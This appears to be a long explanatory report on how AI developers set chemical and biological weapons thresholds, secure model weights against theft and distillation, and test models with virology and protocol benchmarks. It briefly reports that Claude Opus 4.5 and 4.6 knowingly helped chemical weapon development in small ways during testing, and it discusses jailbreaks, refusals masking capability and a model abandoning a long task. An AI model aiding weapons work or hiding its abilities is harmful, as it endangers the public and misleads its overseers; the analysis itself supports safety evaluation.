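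Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on all four weapon types, using multiple-choice questions for chemical weapons and open-ended questions posed by experts for biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. xAI gave Grok 4 a multiple-choice test of chemical knowledge. Meta mentioned expert-designed tests for Llama 4 but gave no details of their scope. The comparison found no disclosed testing of this kind for the models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

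Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 shows a similar gap. It states that evaluations found high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge in Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. The caption of the accompanying table refers to "chemical and biological weapons capabilities", but the table contains only biological tests, including planning exercises for biological weapons, virology tasks and questions about biological laboratory work.

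A separate finding from the same month did concern chemical weapons. SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing* quotes Anthropic as reporting that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly supported their development "in small ways" while operating a computer through its graphical interface. The models therefore did not always refuse, but the finding doesn't show how much their help would benefit someone trying to make a weapon.

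OpenAI gives priority to biological tests because biological threats could be more severe than chemical ones. It uses the results to decide whether a model has reached High or Critical for the whole category, then builds safeguards against both kinds of threat. This works well if models become dangerous in biology first, since the chemical safeguards will then be in place early, but biological tests could miss a model that became dangerous in chemistry first.

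The lack of a chemical test matters most for models that a company has judged to be below the threshold. Anthropic protects its strongest models with ASL-3 safeguards, so a chemical test would probably not change how it treats them. But in February 2026 it kept Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its main commercial models, under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards, and the *Risk Report* contains no chemical test to support that decision.

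### Likelier but smaller attacks

Critics of the focus on biology can argue that chemical and radiological attacks are more likely, even if each would kill fewer people. A developer that concentrates on pandemics may then neglect the attack that a model is most likely to make possible. Records of misuse don't show whether these critics are right. The seven areas of harm in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) include biological misuse and conventional weapons, but not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic may have found no serious cases of these, or it may have looked harder for biological misuse.

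The developers can reply that thresholds are meant for the most severe harm. OpenAI deliberately set a high bar so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles smaller harms through its other safety measures. Anthropic also argues that chemical attackers would probably need many separate attacks to cause a catastrophe, so the authorities would have a chance to detect them before then. That is a good reason to rank chemical weapons below pandemics, but detecting the attackers later would not protect the victims of the first attacks.

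Either chemical or biological attacks can have the higher expected harm, depending on the probabilities assumed. Suppose a model adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a chemical attack that would kill 100 people, and 1 in 100,000 to the chance of a biological attack that would kill a million. The added chemical risk amounts to 1 expected death, and the added biological risk to 10. If the biological figure were 1 in 10 million instead, the added biological risk would be only 0.1 expected deaths, less than the chemical risk. Nobody can measure probabilities this small well enough to tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million. Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage when it ranks threats, and at other times reasons informally.

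Google's lower threshold, the TCL, partly addresses the critics' point. It can cover help with chemical or radiological attacks too small for the CCL, without weakening the CCL as a threshold for catastrophes. Anthropic and OpenAI have no equivalent in their main frameworks, and a model that could help with a small chemical attack but not a catastrophic one would not necessarily trigger their stronger safeguards.

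## Why does weapons capability call for protecting the model's weights from theft?

Most safeguards against misuse, such as classifiers and monitoring, work only while the developer runs the model, so a thief who copies the weights leaves them behind. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is copied too, because training builds it into the weights, but Google warns that whoever holds the weights may be able to remove both kinds of safeguard. In 2025 Anthropic thought further training would probably remove safeguards so easily that a model with publicly released weights might never pass the company's own tests against misuse.

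A stolen model is also far cheaper to use than to build. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), so $1,000 would buy about 150 million words. The thief would also need suitable computers and a description of the model's internal structure, but RAND thought the thief might infer the structure from the weights.

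If users find a way around the safeguards on a product, the developer can fix the flaw, but it can't recall or update a leaked copy of the model on someone else's computer. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

The possibility of theft also affects how a developer should test its models. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to test models without the safety training that could hide their abilities, because an attacker might steal the weights and remove that training. Anthropic also had to allow for improvements that a thief might make in the months after the test.

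### When theft becomes the larger risk

How much a product's safeguards reduce harm depends on how secure the model's weights are. Let *H* be the expected harm that the model would enable if anyone could use it without safeguards. If the safeguards stop 99% of that harm, the product still enables 0.01*H*. Suppose someone steals the weights with probability *q*, and the stolen copy reaches the same people who would have misused an unprotected product. The expected harm from the stolen copy is then *qH*, which is more than the safeguarded product enables whenever *q* is above 1%.

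Better safeguards lower this break-even point. If they stopped 99.9% of the harm, theft would be the larger risk at any probability above 0.1%.

If *q* is the chance of theft, the total expected harm is (1 − *q*) × 0.01*H* + *qH*, because a theft leads to the full harm *H*, and without one the safeguards prevent all but 1% of it. With a 10% chance of theft, the total is 0.109*H*. Raising the effectiveness of the safeguards from 99% to 99.9% would reduce it only to about 0.101*H*, while halving the chance of theft would reduce it to about 0.06*H*.

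The 99% is an assumption, and nobody has measured *q* either. The calculation also leaves out several things that could change the answer a great deal:

- **Reach.** A thief may keep the model private. If the stolen copy enabled only 5% of the harm that an unprotected product would, theft would become the larger risk at a probability of 20% instead of 1%.
- **Skill and equipment.** Some people who could misuse a website couldn't run a very large model themselves, although one person with the right computers could run it for many others.
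- **Alteration.** A thief could train the model to be better at weapons work, in which case the stolen copy might enable more harm than *H*.
- **Time.** A 1% chance of theft each year adds up to nearly 5% over five years. On the other hand, if an equally capable model becomes freely available a year after the theft, the theft has added only a year of danger.

Reach probably matters most. The case for strong security against novice attackers depends largely on whether a thief would pass the model on.

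### RAND's five security levels

An attacker with enough money and time could steal any set of weights, so a developer has to decide which attackers to stop. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and abilities. Each security level is the protection needed to withstand the matching class.

| Security level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
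| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

To build the scale, the researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking into buildings. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker targeting an average technology company. The researchers assigned defences to the levels partly based on these ratings. Eight methods were probably feasible only for the two strongest classes, so only SL4 and SL5 need defences against them.

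The experts agreed more about weaker attackers than about states, and they agreed that insiders are a serious danger. RAND warned that its ratings for states may be too low, because most state operations never become public and a state that has built a hacking tool can reuse it with little extra effort.

The large size of a model's weights helps the defender. A frontier model takes up terabytes, and few employees need to read the whole file. An engineer can memorise a training technique, but not terabytes of weights. According to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025), Anthropic's ASL-3 protections limit outbound traffic because the weights are so large. If an attacker could send out only 10 gigabytes a day without being noticed, a two-terabyte model would take 200 days to steal, giving the company that long to discover the break-in.

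### What each framework asks for

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, as of May 2025, was meant to make the company "highly protected" against most attackers, including activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and, with an exception discussed below, its own employees. The standard also covered state hacking campaigns that were not aimed specifically at Anthropic. It did not cover states that targeted the company specifically, or about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic said it excluded these attackers because the model should not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, which it would confirm by further testing.

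Anthropic expected the standard to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. If the company could not meet the standard, even with temporary measures, the policy required it to delete the weights.

Under its current policy, Anthropic still plans on ASL-3 or better for both known and novel weapons. For known weapons, its recommendations to the industry, which do not bind Anthropic itself, call for precautions against opportunistic theft. For novel weapons, the recommendations would probably require security close to SL4, depending on which capable attackers remain outside any credible system of rules.

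Anthropic's 2025 policy included a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. The company expected that models reaching it would require ASL-4 security, the level meant to stop theft by states. It has since dropped the threshold.

OpenAI lists the security practices it requires for a model at High. Employees get only the access their jobs require and log in with multi-factor authentication. More than one person must approve changes to critical infrastructure, staff monitor systems around the clock, and outside auditors regularly check the controls. OpenAI intends these practices to protect against outsiders and insiders, but it doesn't name a RAND level or a class of attacker. An auditor could check whether OpenAI follows each practice, but the list doesn't show whether together they would stop a crime syndicate.

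Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for a model at its CCL for CBRN weapons. This is SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The additions may include background checks, a team dedicated to insider risk, and mock attacks that imitate well-resourced hackers. Google adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the specific measures RAND suggested for each.

Google can also accept a different level of security if it judges that level adequate, for example because it matches what other companies provide for similar models. It can accept openly released weights if it thinks the benefits outweigh the risks.

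| Developer | Threshold | Security | Attackers it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: known weapons | ASL-3 or better | Most non-state attackers (as of May 2025) |
| Anthropic | CB-2: novel weapons | ASL-3 or better; about SL4 recommended for the industry | Even well-resourced attackers, under the recommendation |
| OpenAI | High | A list of required practices | Outsiders and insiders; no class given |
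| OpenAI | Critical | Not yet specified; development halts until it is | None stated |
| Google | CBRN uplift CCL | Security Level 2+ recommended | Those covered by SL2, plus insiders and well-resourced non-state groups |
| Google | CBRN uplift TCL | Whatever Google judges adequate | None stated |

### Are the likeliest attackers capable thieves?

Google stops at 2+ because it expects the people who would gain most from a model at its CBRN threshold to have low to medium resources. It considers such people unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of RAND's third class, the syndicates and insiders.

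This reasoning works if thieves don't share the weights they steal. Suppose a group of novices has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights and would gain a great deal from them, while a state has a 30% chance and would gain almost nothing. The risk from each is modest because neither has both a high chance of success and a lot to gain.

They can apply to the same theft, however, if the thief leaks or sells the weights, because the novices then don't need to steal the model themselves. If a criminal group has a 5% chance of stealing the weights in a given year, and a 20% chance of then selling or publishing them, the yearly chance of a leak is 1%. If the leaked copy reaches everyone who would have misused an unprotected product, the expected harm from one year of this risk equals the harm that gets past safeguards that are 99% effective.

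An activist might publish stolen weights on principle, and a criminal might sell them to several buyers. A rival company or a state would have good reason to keep the model to itself but might fail to do so. RAND notes that even US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches, and it cites a 2017 report that WikiLeaks had obtained a collection of the CIA's hacking tools.

Google's reasoning has a further weakness. RAND's third class is very broad and includes terrorists and disgruntled employees. An employee with the right access could steal the weights with hardly any money. The link between resources and hacking skill may also be weakening because AI models can now do some of the hacking, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. A poorly funded group with a model that capable could be better at stealing weights than one would expect from its budget.

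Defenders of moderate security can reply that the most capable thieves are mostly states, and that states which want these weapons have their own programmes. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it left targeted state attacks out of ASL-3. The argument is fairly persuasive for known weapons, since a model that meets a threshold for helping novices may not help a government laboratory.

This argument is less persuasive for novel weapons. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold describes a well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist, and a state programme could lack one too. A government may also be much better at hacking than at biology, and RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. This is presumably why Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for novel weapons.

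Google recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. It sets these higher levels because it thinks a thief could use such a model to build still more powerful ones. For CBRN weapons, it concedes that a leak could be highly damaging because defences against some of these threats are hard to build, and that is a reason for more security. Google's argument about incapable thieves justifies not demanding protection against the most determined states when a model helps only novices, but the possibility of a leak makes it a weak reason to stop short of SL3.

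Google also argues that its recommendations will do little good unless the whole field follows them. Otherwise, a thief could get the same capability from a less secure company.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, in what it described as a "minor revision" to a footnote. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now also excluded "sophisticated insiders" in general. Eight days later Anthropic announced that it was activating ASL-3 for the first time, as a precaution, for Claude Opus 4.

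Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, which makes the word misleading. The term meant anyone who had lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access. An engineer with no skill in espionage would count if the job came with that access. The standard still covered employees without such access, who would find it hardest to steal the weights.

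For CBRN weapons, Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. It was worried that many people would gain access to an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets past a product's safeguards on many kinds of question. Anthropic also argued that relatively few employees could steal the model, so they did not significantly affect the risk.

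Critics said that a company should not lower a standard just before having to meet it, and they suspected that Anthropic might not have met the old one. The timing doesn't prove this, since the policy allowed temporary measures, which Anthropic may have used. Critics also pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell how many employees the exclusion covered, because Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights. If the exclusion covered most of the technical staff, the revision was not minor.

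The exclusion could also weaken protection against outsiders. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, which gives them that employee's access. The standard still required Anthropic to withstand organised criminals, so in principle Anthropic had to deal with this. But it no longer had to show that its controls could stop a dishonest engineer, and controls that could do so would also stop a criminal using an honest engineer's account.

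Anthropic's point about jailbreaks is reasonable but incomplete. Anyone with an account can look for a jailbreak, while only a limited number of people can steal weights. But if stolen weights were leaked, large numbers of people would also have an unguarded model, and Anthropic could not fix the leak as it could fix a jailbreak. Because one employee would be enough to carry out a theft, it matters less that there are few of them.

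The change affected what Anthropic had to demonstrate, but not necessarily what it did. In October 2024, Anthropic published security plans, which it called non-binding, that would restrict even trusted staff. Employees would get only temporary access to weights, would need a colleague's approval, and might come across fake weights planted to expose intruders.

Anthropic now recommends that developers of models that could automate AI research treat insiders much more strictly, restricting even their own chief executives. It makes no comparable recommendation in its chemical and biological thresholds.

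### How secure are the developers?

Outsiders have little evidence about how well any company protects its weights. Describing defences in detail would help attackers, and a company with no known thefts may have been secure, lucky or unaware of a break-in. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that no company states its security level publicly, but personally estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4.

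If the estimate is right, most companies' security was close to what Google recommends for CBRN weapons capability and well short of what Anthropic recommends when the weapons are novel. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not map exactly onto RAND's scale. It covers criminal groups that belong to RAND's SL3, but it excludes some of the insiders that SL3 is also meant to withstand.

The step from SL3 to SL4 is large. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scale to the techniques companies use to build models in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They found that the two lowest levels consist mostly of good practice that many developers may already follow, and that a company could probably reach the third while still looking like an ordinary company. The top two levels could require isolated buildings, government-standard staff vetting and limits on researchers' travel.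 Some of these measures may be impossible without a government's help.

Protecting weights alone would probably cost less than also protecting techniques, which are harder to secure because they exist in people's heads and conversations too. But secure buildings and vetted suppliers would take years to arrange. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may eventually need the top levels of security to start planning now.

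Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched its "moonshot" research projects, which include attempts at unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers. Its policy links this work to models that could automate AI research, but a successful project would presumably also protect models with weapons capability, since they are stored and run in much the same way.

### Copying a model without stealing it

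An attacker may be able to reproduce some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects its answers, and trains a second model to respond similarly. Companies do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Someone can also do it covertly to a competitor's model, using only customer accounts.

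RAND included distillation, which means training another model on the original's answers, among its 38 ways of getting at a model's weights because the result can imitate the original without being a copy. The experts agreed that the feasibility of this and other AI-specific attacks was very uncertain. Distillation can be cheap. At RAND's estimate of the cost of running a model, a billion tokens of answers would cost about $5,000, though a customer would pay the developer's price and would also need a fairly capable model to train.

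Deployment safeguards offer some protection against distillation but none against theft. If classifiers block the model's most dangerous answers, nobody can collect those answers to train a second model. The second model may still learn general skills in biology, planning or troubleshooting from harmless answers, and it will lack the first company's classifiers and monitoring. It is unclear how much weapons-relevant ability would carry over this way. That probably depends on how much of the ability is specific dangerous knowledge and how much is general scientific skill.

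A developer can also look for distillation directly, because it tends to require an unusual number of requests, though spreading them over many accounts makes it harder to notice. Anthropic's ASL-2 security standard included a commitment to protect against distillation until October 2024. Anthropic dropped it because models at that level had not reached a dangerous threshold, but acknowledged that distillation remained a concern for more capable ones. Yet its May 2025 security standard for more capable models, ASL-3, contained no specific requirement on distillation. OpenAI's list of security practices for High capability doesn't contain one either.

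Another route is to steal or rediscover the techniques used to train the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model two years later with an eighth of the original computing power. Securing the weights can delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but the delay gets shorter as training becomes more efficient.

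## What can benchmarks and expert testing show about a model's capability?

A developer can put safeguards in place on time only if it notices that a model has become dangerous. Most of its tests for this examine the model alone, rather than people attempting a task with the model's help. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that allow scores to be compared across models. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biological tests of eight companies. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

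Benchmarks and expert testing measure what a model knows or can do by itself. The thresholds mostly concern how much the model would help someone trying to make a weapon, so the developer still has to judge how much help a score implies.

### From quiz questions to open-ended probing

The simplest tests use multiple-choice science questions to check whether a model has the background knowledge someone would need at the planning stage. The best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) of 2024, which has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Its designers wanted to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous information, and Ho and Berg thought many of its questions were like quiz questions. By June 2025 the benchmark was largely saturated, meaning the leading models scored so well that it could hardly distinguish between them. Google DeepMind and xAI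 still used it for models they released that year, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Troubleshooting questions are harder to answer from a textbook. Laboratory scientists describe an experiment that has gone wrong, and the model has to work out why. These questions are a proxy for the production stage, where someone with a correct protocol may still fail in the laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bases them on the hypothesis that one of a novice's main obstacles is learning laboratory skills, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words.

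Other tests require long written answers. World-Class Biology is a set of 96 questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that makes many of the tests developers use. The model responds to a research scenario, and graders compare its answer with an expert's list of points it must include and errors it must not make. The questions call for knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, so they are more relevant to research into novel weapons than to a novice following a known method. The model cannot guess from a list of options, but the grading is less certain than in a multiple-choice test. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading by a jury of three other language models that decided by majority vote.

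In agentic tasks, the model independently carries out many steps using biological software. These tasks mostly represent design and acquisition. Anthropic uses two long virology tasks, developed with SecureBio and two other companies, that cover planning how to obtain a virus from start to finish. SecureBio's ABC-Bench tests whether a model can design DNA, get an order past DNA suppliers' screening, and program a laboratory robot. Its ABLE test has nine tasks in which the model uses specialised AI protein-design tools. All of these tasks take place on a computer. Reflection AI points out that passing ABC-Bench's automatic checks does not show that a supplier would accept the model's order or that the design would work in a laboratory.

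Specialists can also question a model freely about any stage. In April 2026, SecureBio had three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spend about 22 hours with pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When one of them gave the model a set of samples and a research aim, it proposed experiments that largely matched those in a follow-up study that was not yet published. This kind of testing can reveal abilities that benchmark writers didn't think to test, but the findings depend on who the testers are and how long they spend.

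For its September 2026 system card on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches, and a 4 meant rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0, so the result from such a small panel can depend on which chemists are chosen.

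The reviewers also found figures that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and others that turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. An expert's rating may therefore overstate the help a novice would get, because the expert corrects the model along the way. It may also understate that help, because the expert already knows much of what a novice would learn.

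### The Virology Capabilities Test

Several developers use SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), first published in 2025. Ho and Berg considered it much more informative than WMDP because it poses practical problems whose answers are meant to be impossible to find online. Virologists who had or were studying for doctorates wrote its 322 questions and reviewed each other's work. The questions cover laboratory methods that have both legitimate and dangerous uses, but leave out overtly hazardous material.

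Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. If each statement is equally likely to be true or false, a model guessing at random would get a four-statement question right 1 time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about 1 time in 1,000.

In 2025, thirty-six expert virologists took the test with internet access, answering questions from their own specialities. They scored 22.1% on average, and an expert who scored 30.8% did better than 78% of the group. The leading models had already passed the experts' average by the time Ho and Berg published their review that June.

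Under all-or-nothing scoring, one misjudged statement makes the whole answer wrong, so the share of questions answered correctly is usually lower than the share of statements judged correctly. If every question had six statements and a person's judgements of them were independent, someone who judged 78% of statements correctly would get about 23% of questions right, and someone who judged 90% correctly would get about 53%. The gap between experts and today's models may therefore be smaller when measured by statement than by question.

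GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the VCT in SecureBio's April 2026 tests, higher than every expert who had taken it. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5 reports 59% for that model, 56% for Mythos 5, 47% for Opus 4.8 and 45% for Sonnet 5. In September, OpenAI reported 55.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The companies ran the test themselves with different settings, so a gap of a few points between their models may mean little.

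SecureBio released a revised version with 279 questions in July 2026. Reflection AI ran the 107 questions that need no images on thirteen open-weight models. GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4%, and Reflection AI's own model, Beam, scored 52%. Experts scored 21.1% on the same questions. These results aren't directly comparable with scores on the full test, but they leave little doubt that models now commonly score far above the experts.

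The best models still get about 40% of VCT questions wrong, so in one sense the test is not saturated. But a further gain of ten points wouldn't change how Anthropic or OpenAI interprets the result, because new frontier models already easily pass the marks both companies use. Anthropic treats a score as notable once it reaches the experts' average, and OpenAI's mark is 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of experts.

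The experts' low scores also make a good score harder to interpret. Most of these working virologists got fewer than a third of the questions right, so doing well on the VCT evidently isn't necessary for practical success in virology, and it might not be sufficient either.

### Laboratory protocols and the scores of 2026

OpenAI uses the VCT and three other tests to judge whether a model has reached its High threshold.

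ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions adapted from LAB-Bench, a set of biology benchmarks by the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question presents a published protocol with a serious error added and describes the failed result, and the model must explain how to fix the protocol. OpenAI gave the questions to 19 scientists with doctorates and used their 80th-percentile score, 54%, as its point of comparison. Astra scored 41.4%. LAB-Bench's original multiple-choice questions were largely saturated by June 2025, so OpenAI has made the test much harder by removing the answer options. Ho and Berg doubt that such artificial errors resemble real ones, and note that an attacker could look up the correct version of a public protocol.

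TroubleshootingBench avoids that last problem. Scientists wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves, changed several steps in any that came from a publication, and wrote three questions about each. The 80th-percentile score among 12 experts was 36.4%, and Astra scored 48.4%.

The third test, built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, has 60 multiple-choice questions covering all five stages of creating a biological threat. Some of the answers are known only to people who have tried the procedure or who know the researchers involved. OpenAI's mark is 80%, the score a person would get by always choosing the experts' most common answer. Astra scored 63.3%, but declined to answer many questions fully. If every refusal counts as a correct answer, its score is 90%.

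SecureBio has also built two tests modeled on the VCT. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers viruses that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory methods.

| Test | Experts' score | Model | Model's score | With refusals counted as correct | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% on average | GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 63.1% | OpenAI |
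| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% at the 80th percentile | GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 45.4% | OpenAI |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | GPT-6 Astra | 48.4% | 63.5% | OpenAI |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 80% by consensus | GPT-6 Astra | 63.3% | 90.0% | OpenAI |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Median below 31% | GPT-5.5 | 64.7% | Not reported | SecureBio |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Median below 33% | GPT-5.5 | 56.2% | Not reported | SecureBio |
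| World-Class Biology | Average below 14% | GPT-5.5 | 53.2% | Not reported | SecureBio |

OpenAI thinks the Gryphon test may be saturated and TroubleshootingBench may be close to it, and is considering retiring both. A score of 48% may be near the practical ceiling, which could be well below 100% if some questions are ambiguous or have disputed answers.

Models are also nearing the maximum score on some agentic tests. Three of the thirteen models that Reflection AI tested completed ABC-Bench's DNA design task every time, and eleven solved all ten of its problems at least once in three attempts. On Anthropic's long virology tasks, Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872, just above the 0.80 that the company considers notable. The screening task is harder. The best score in Reflection AI's comparison was 46.2%, and Opus 5 succeeded on 7 of 10 targets in Anthropic's version, short of the 10 required for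 the lowest level of concern. Anthropic doubts that score differences on this task reflect real-world differences, and plans to drop it.

Models have more room to improve on tests for novel weapons. OpenAI uses four such tests for its Critical threshold, three of them new in September 2026. In each, the model must predict the results of biological experiments. Astra scored below the required mark on all four. On one, which involved predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function, it scored 0.40 against a mark of 0.60. OpenAI concedes that such marks are difficult to set, and it based those for the three new tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

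A model that narrowly fails a test at one threshold can pass at a lower one. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, gave OpenAI and Anthropic tests of whether a model can predict which altered versions of a harmless virus will assemble properly. OpenAI's threshold is more than twice the score of a simple baseline program, and Astra fell short of it. Anthropic considers a result notable if the model beats a similar program, which Opus 5 did. The tests differ in other ways too, but a reader who saw only "passed" and "failed" might wrongly conclude that Opus 5 was far ahead.

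Short tasks can also hide weaknesses that matter in a long project. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on several of Anthropic's automated tests. Anthropic then gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to run a protein-design project that called for 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 made two attempts. In one it abandoned part of the goal and produced 17 designs, and in the other it produced none and did nothing for the last eight hours. There were only three runs, and Opus 5 was an early version, but the results suggest that models with equal benchmark scores can differ in how useful they would be to a weapons team.

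### Why a low score says more than a high one

Ho and Berg argue that a model that does badly on these benchmarks probably adds little biological risk, but that a good result is highly ambiguous. A model needs to know the science to give dangerous help, but that knowledge isn't sufficient.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model is dangerous. It runs a test that a dangerous model would pass 99% of the time and a harmless one 90% of the time, because harmless models now know a lot of biology too. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is dangerous after a pass is

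(0.30 × 0.99) ÷ (0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.32.

The pass has moved the developer's estimate from 30% to only 32%. After a fail, the probability is

(0.30 × 0.01) ÷ (0.30 × 0.01 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ 0.04.

If the model failed the test, that would therefore come close to ruling out the danger, but the developer has only about a 7% chance of seeing it fail. That chance shrinks towards zero as models improve. The test would still be good at clearing weak models, but no current frontier model is weak.

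A few years ago the same test might have been far more useful. If harmless models had passed it only 20% of the time, a pass would have raised the estimate from 30% to 68%, and a fail would have lowered it to less than 1%.

More tests of the same kind add little evidence. Five passes on five such tests would raise the estimate from 30% to about 41% if the results were independent, but the true figure would be lower because a model with enough virology knowledge for one test will probably do well on the others.

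Anthropic has acknowledged the problem in its testing for another danger, the automation of AI research. It once used a set of tasks to rule out that its models had this ability, but Opus 5 beats the best human results on all but two of them. The company still publishes the scores but no longer relies on them.

The essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* proposes harder tests as one remedy. Suppose a dangerous model would pass a harder test 60% of the time and a harmless one only 10%. A pass would raise the estimated probability that the model is dangerous from 30% to 72%, and a fail would lower it to 16%. The harder test is much better at confirming danger but worse at ruling it out, since a dangerous model fails it fairly often. It is also expensive to write, and developers can't be sure how long it will stay hard. Participants in discussions reported by the Federation of American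 Scientists (2026) said that testing was already falling behind the models.

### Getting a model to do its best

A low score is reassuring only if the developer has tried hard enough to get a high one. This effort, called elicitation, includes writing better instructions, providing software tools, allowing more time and attempts, and sometimes training the model further. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on the model's capability, because someone else might find a way to get better performance from the model.

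Poor elicitation can keep a test from ruling out danger. In the example above, a dangerous model failed 1% of the time. If refusals or unclear instructions made it fail 10% of the time, as often as a harmless model, a fail would leave the developer's estimate unchanged at 30%.

A model's score can depend on answer formatting and the number of attempts allowed. Reflection AI's standard instructions showed models an answer format containing a dollar sign. Some models copied the sign into their answers, and the scoring program would have treated those answers as missing if Reflection AI hadn't corrected for it. On ABC-Bench's screening task, Beam averaged 27.9% but reached 51.6% when only the best of three attempts counted. An attacker could also try several times, but would have to recognise which attempt was good.

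The largest obstacle to measuring a model's capability is often its training to refuse dangerous requests, which can greatly distort its score. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, yet did better than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered.

Testers count refusals in different ways, which can change a model's score. On OpenAI's 60-question Gryphon test, Astra scores 63% if refusals count as failures and 90% if they count as successes. These scores correspond to 38 and 54 questions, which implies about 16 refusals. Excluding those refusals gives 38 correct answers out of 44, or about 86%. OpenAI uses the highest figure as a cautious upper bound. Excluding refusals can mislead if the model refuses mainly the hardest questions or mainly the easiest, though it seems fairer than the other two methods.

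A model can also reveal part of an answer while refusing to give it. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes refused a dangerous design task and then suggested a safer alternative that contained much of the answer. On one ABLE task, it refused in every run and still earned points.

For these reasons, developers often test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has not been trained to refuse. Anthropic tests several versions, including a helpful-only one, and for Opus 5 it reported the highest score on each test. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biological tasks, though Anthropic did not think this affected its conclusions. Removing refusals doesn't necessarily raise a score. On OpenAI's protein-function test, the helpful-only model scored 0.35, slightly below the ordinary version of Astra.

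Outsiders often can't tell how thoroughly a developer tried to elicit a model's abilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with STREAM, a list of 23 things that such reports should disclose. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its ProtocolQA test. The need to keep dangerous details secret can justify some gaps, but Ho and Berg point out that companies also leave out harmless information, such as how they elicited a model's abilities. They add that a company has an incentive to test too little, since a high score brings extra safety work.

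### Models that recognise a test

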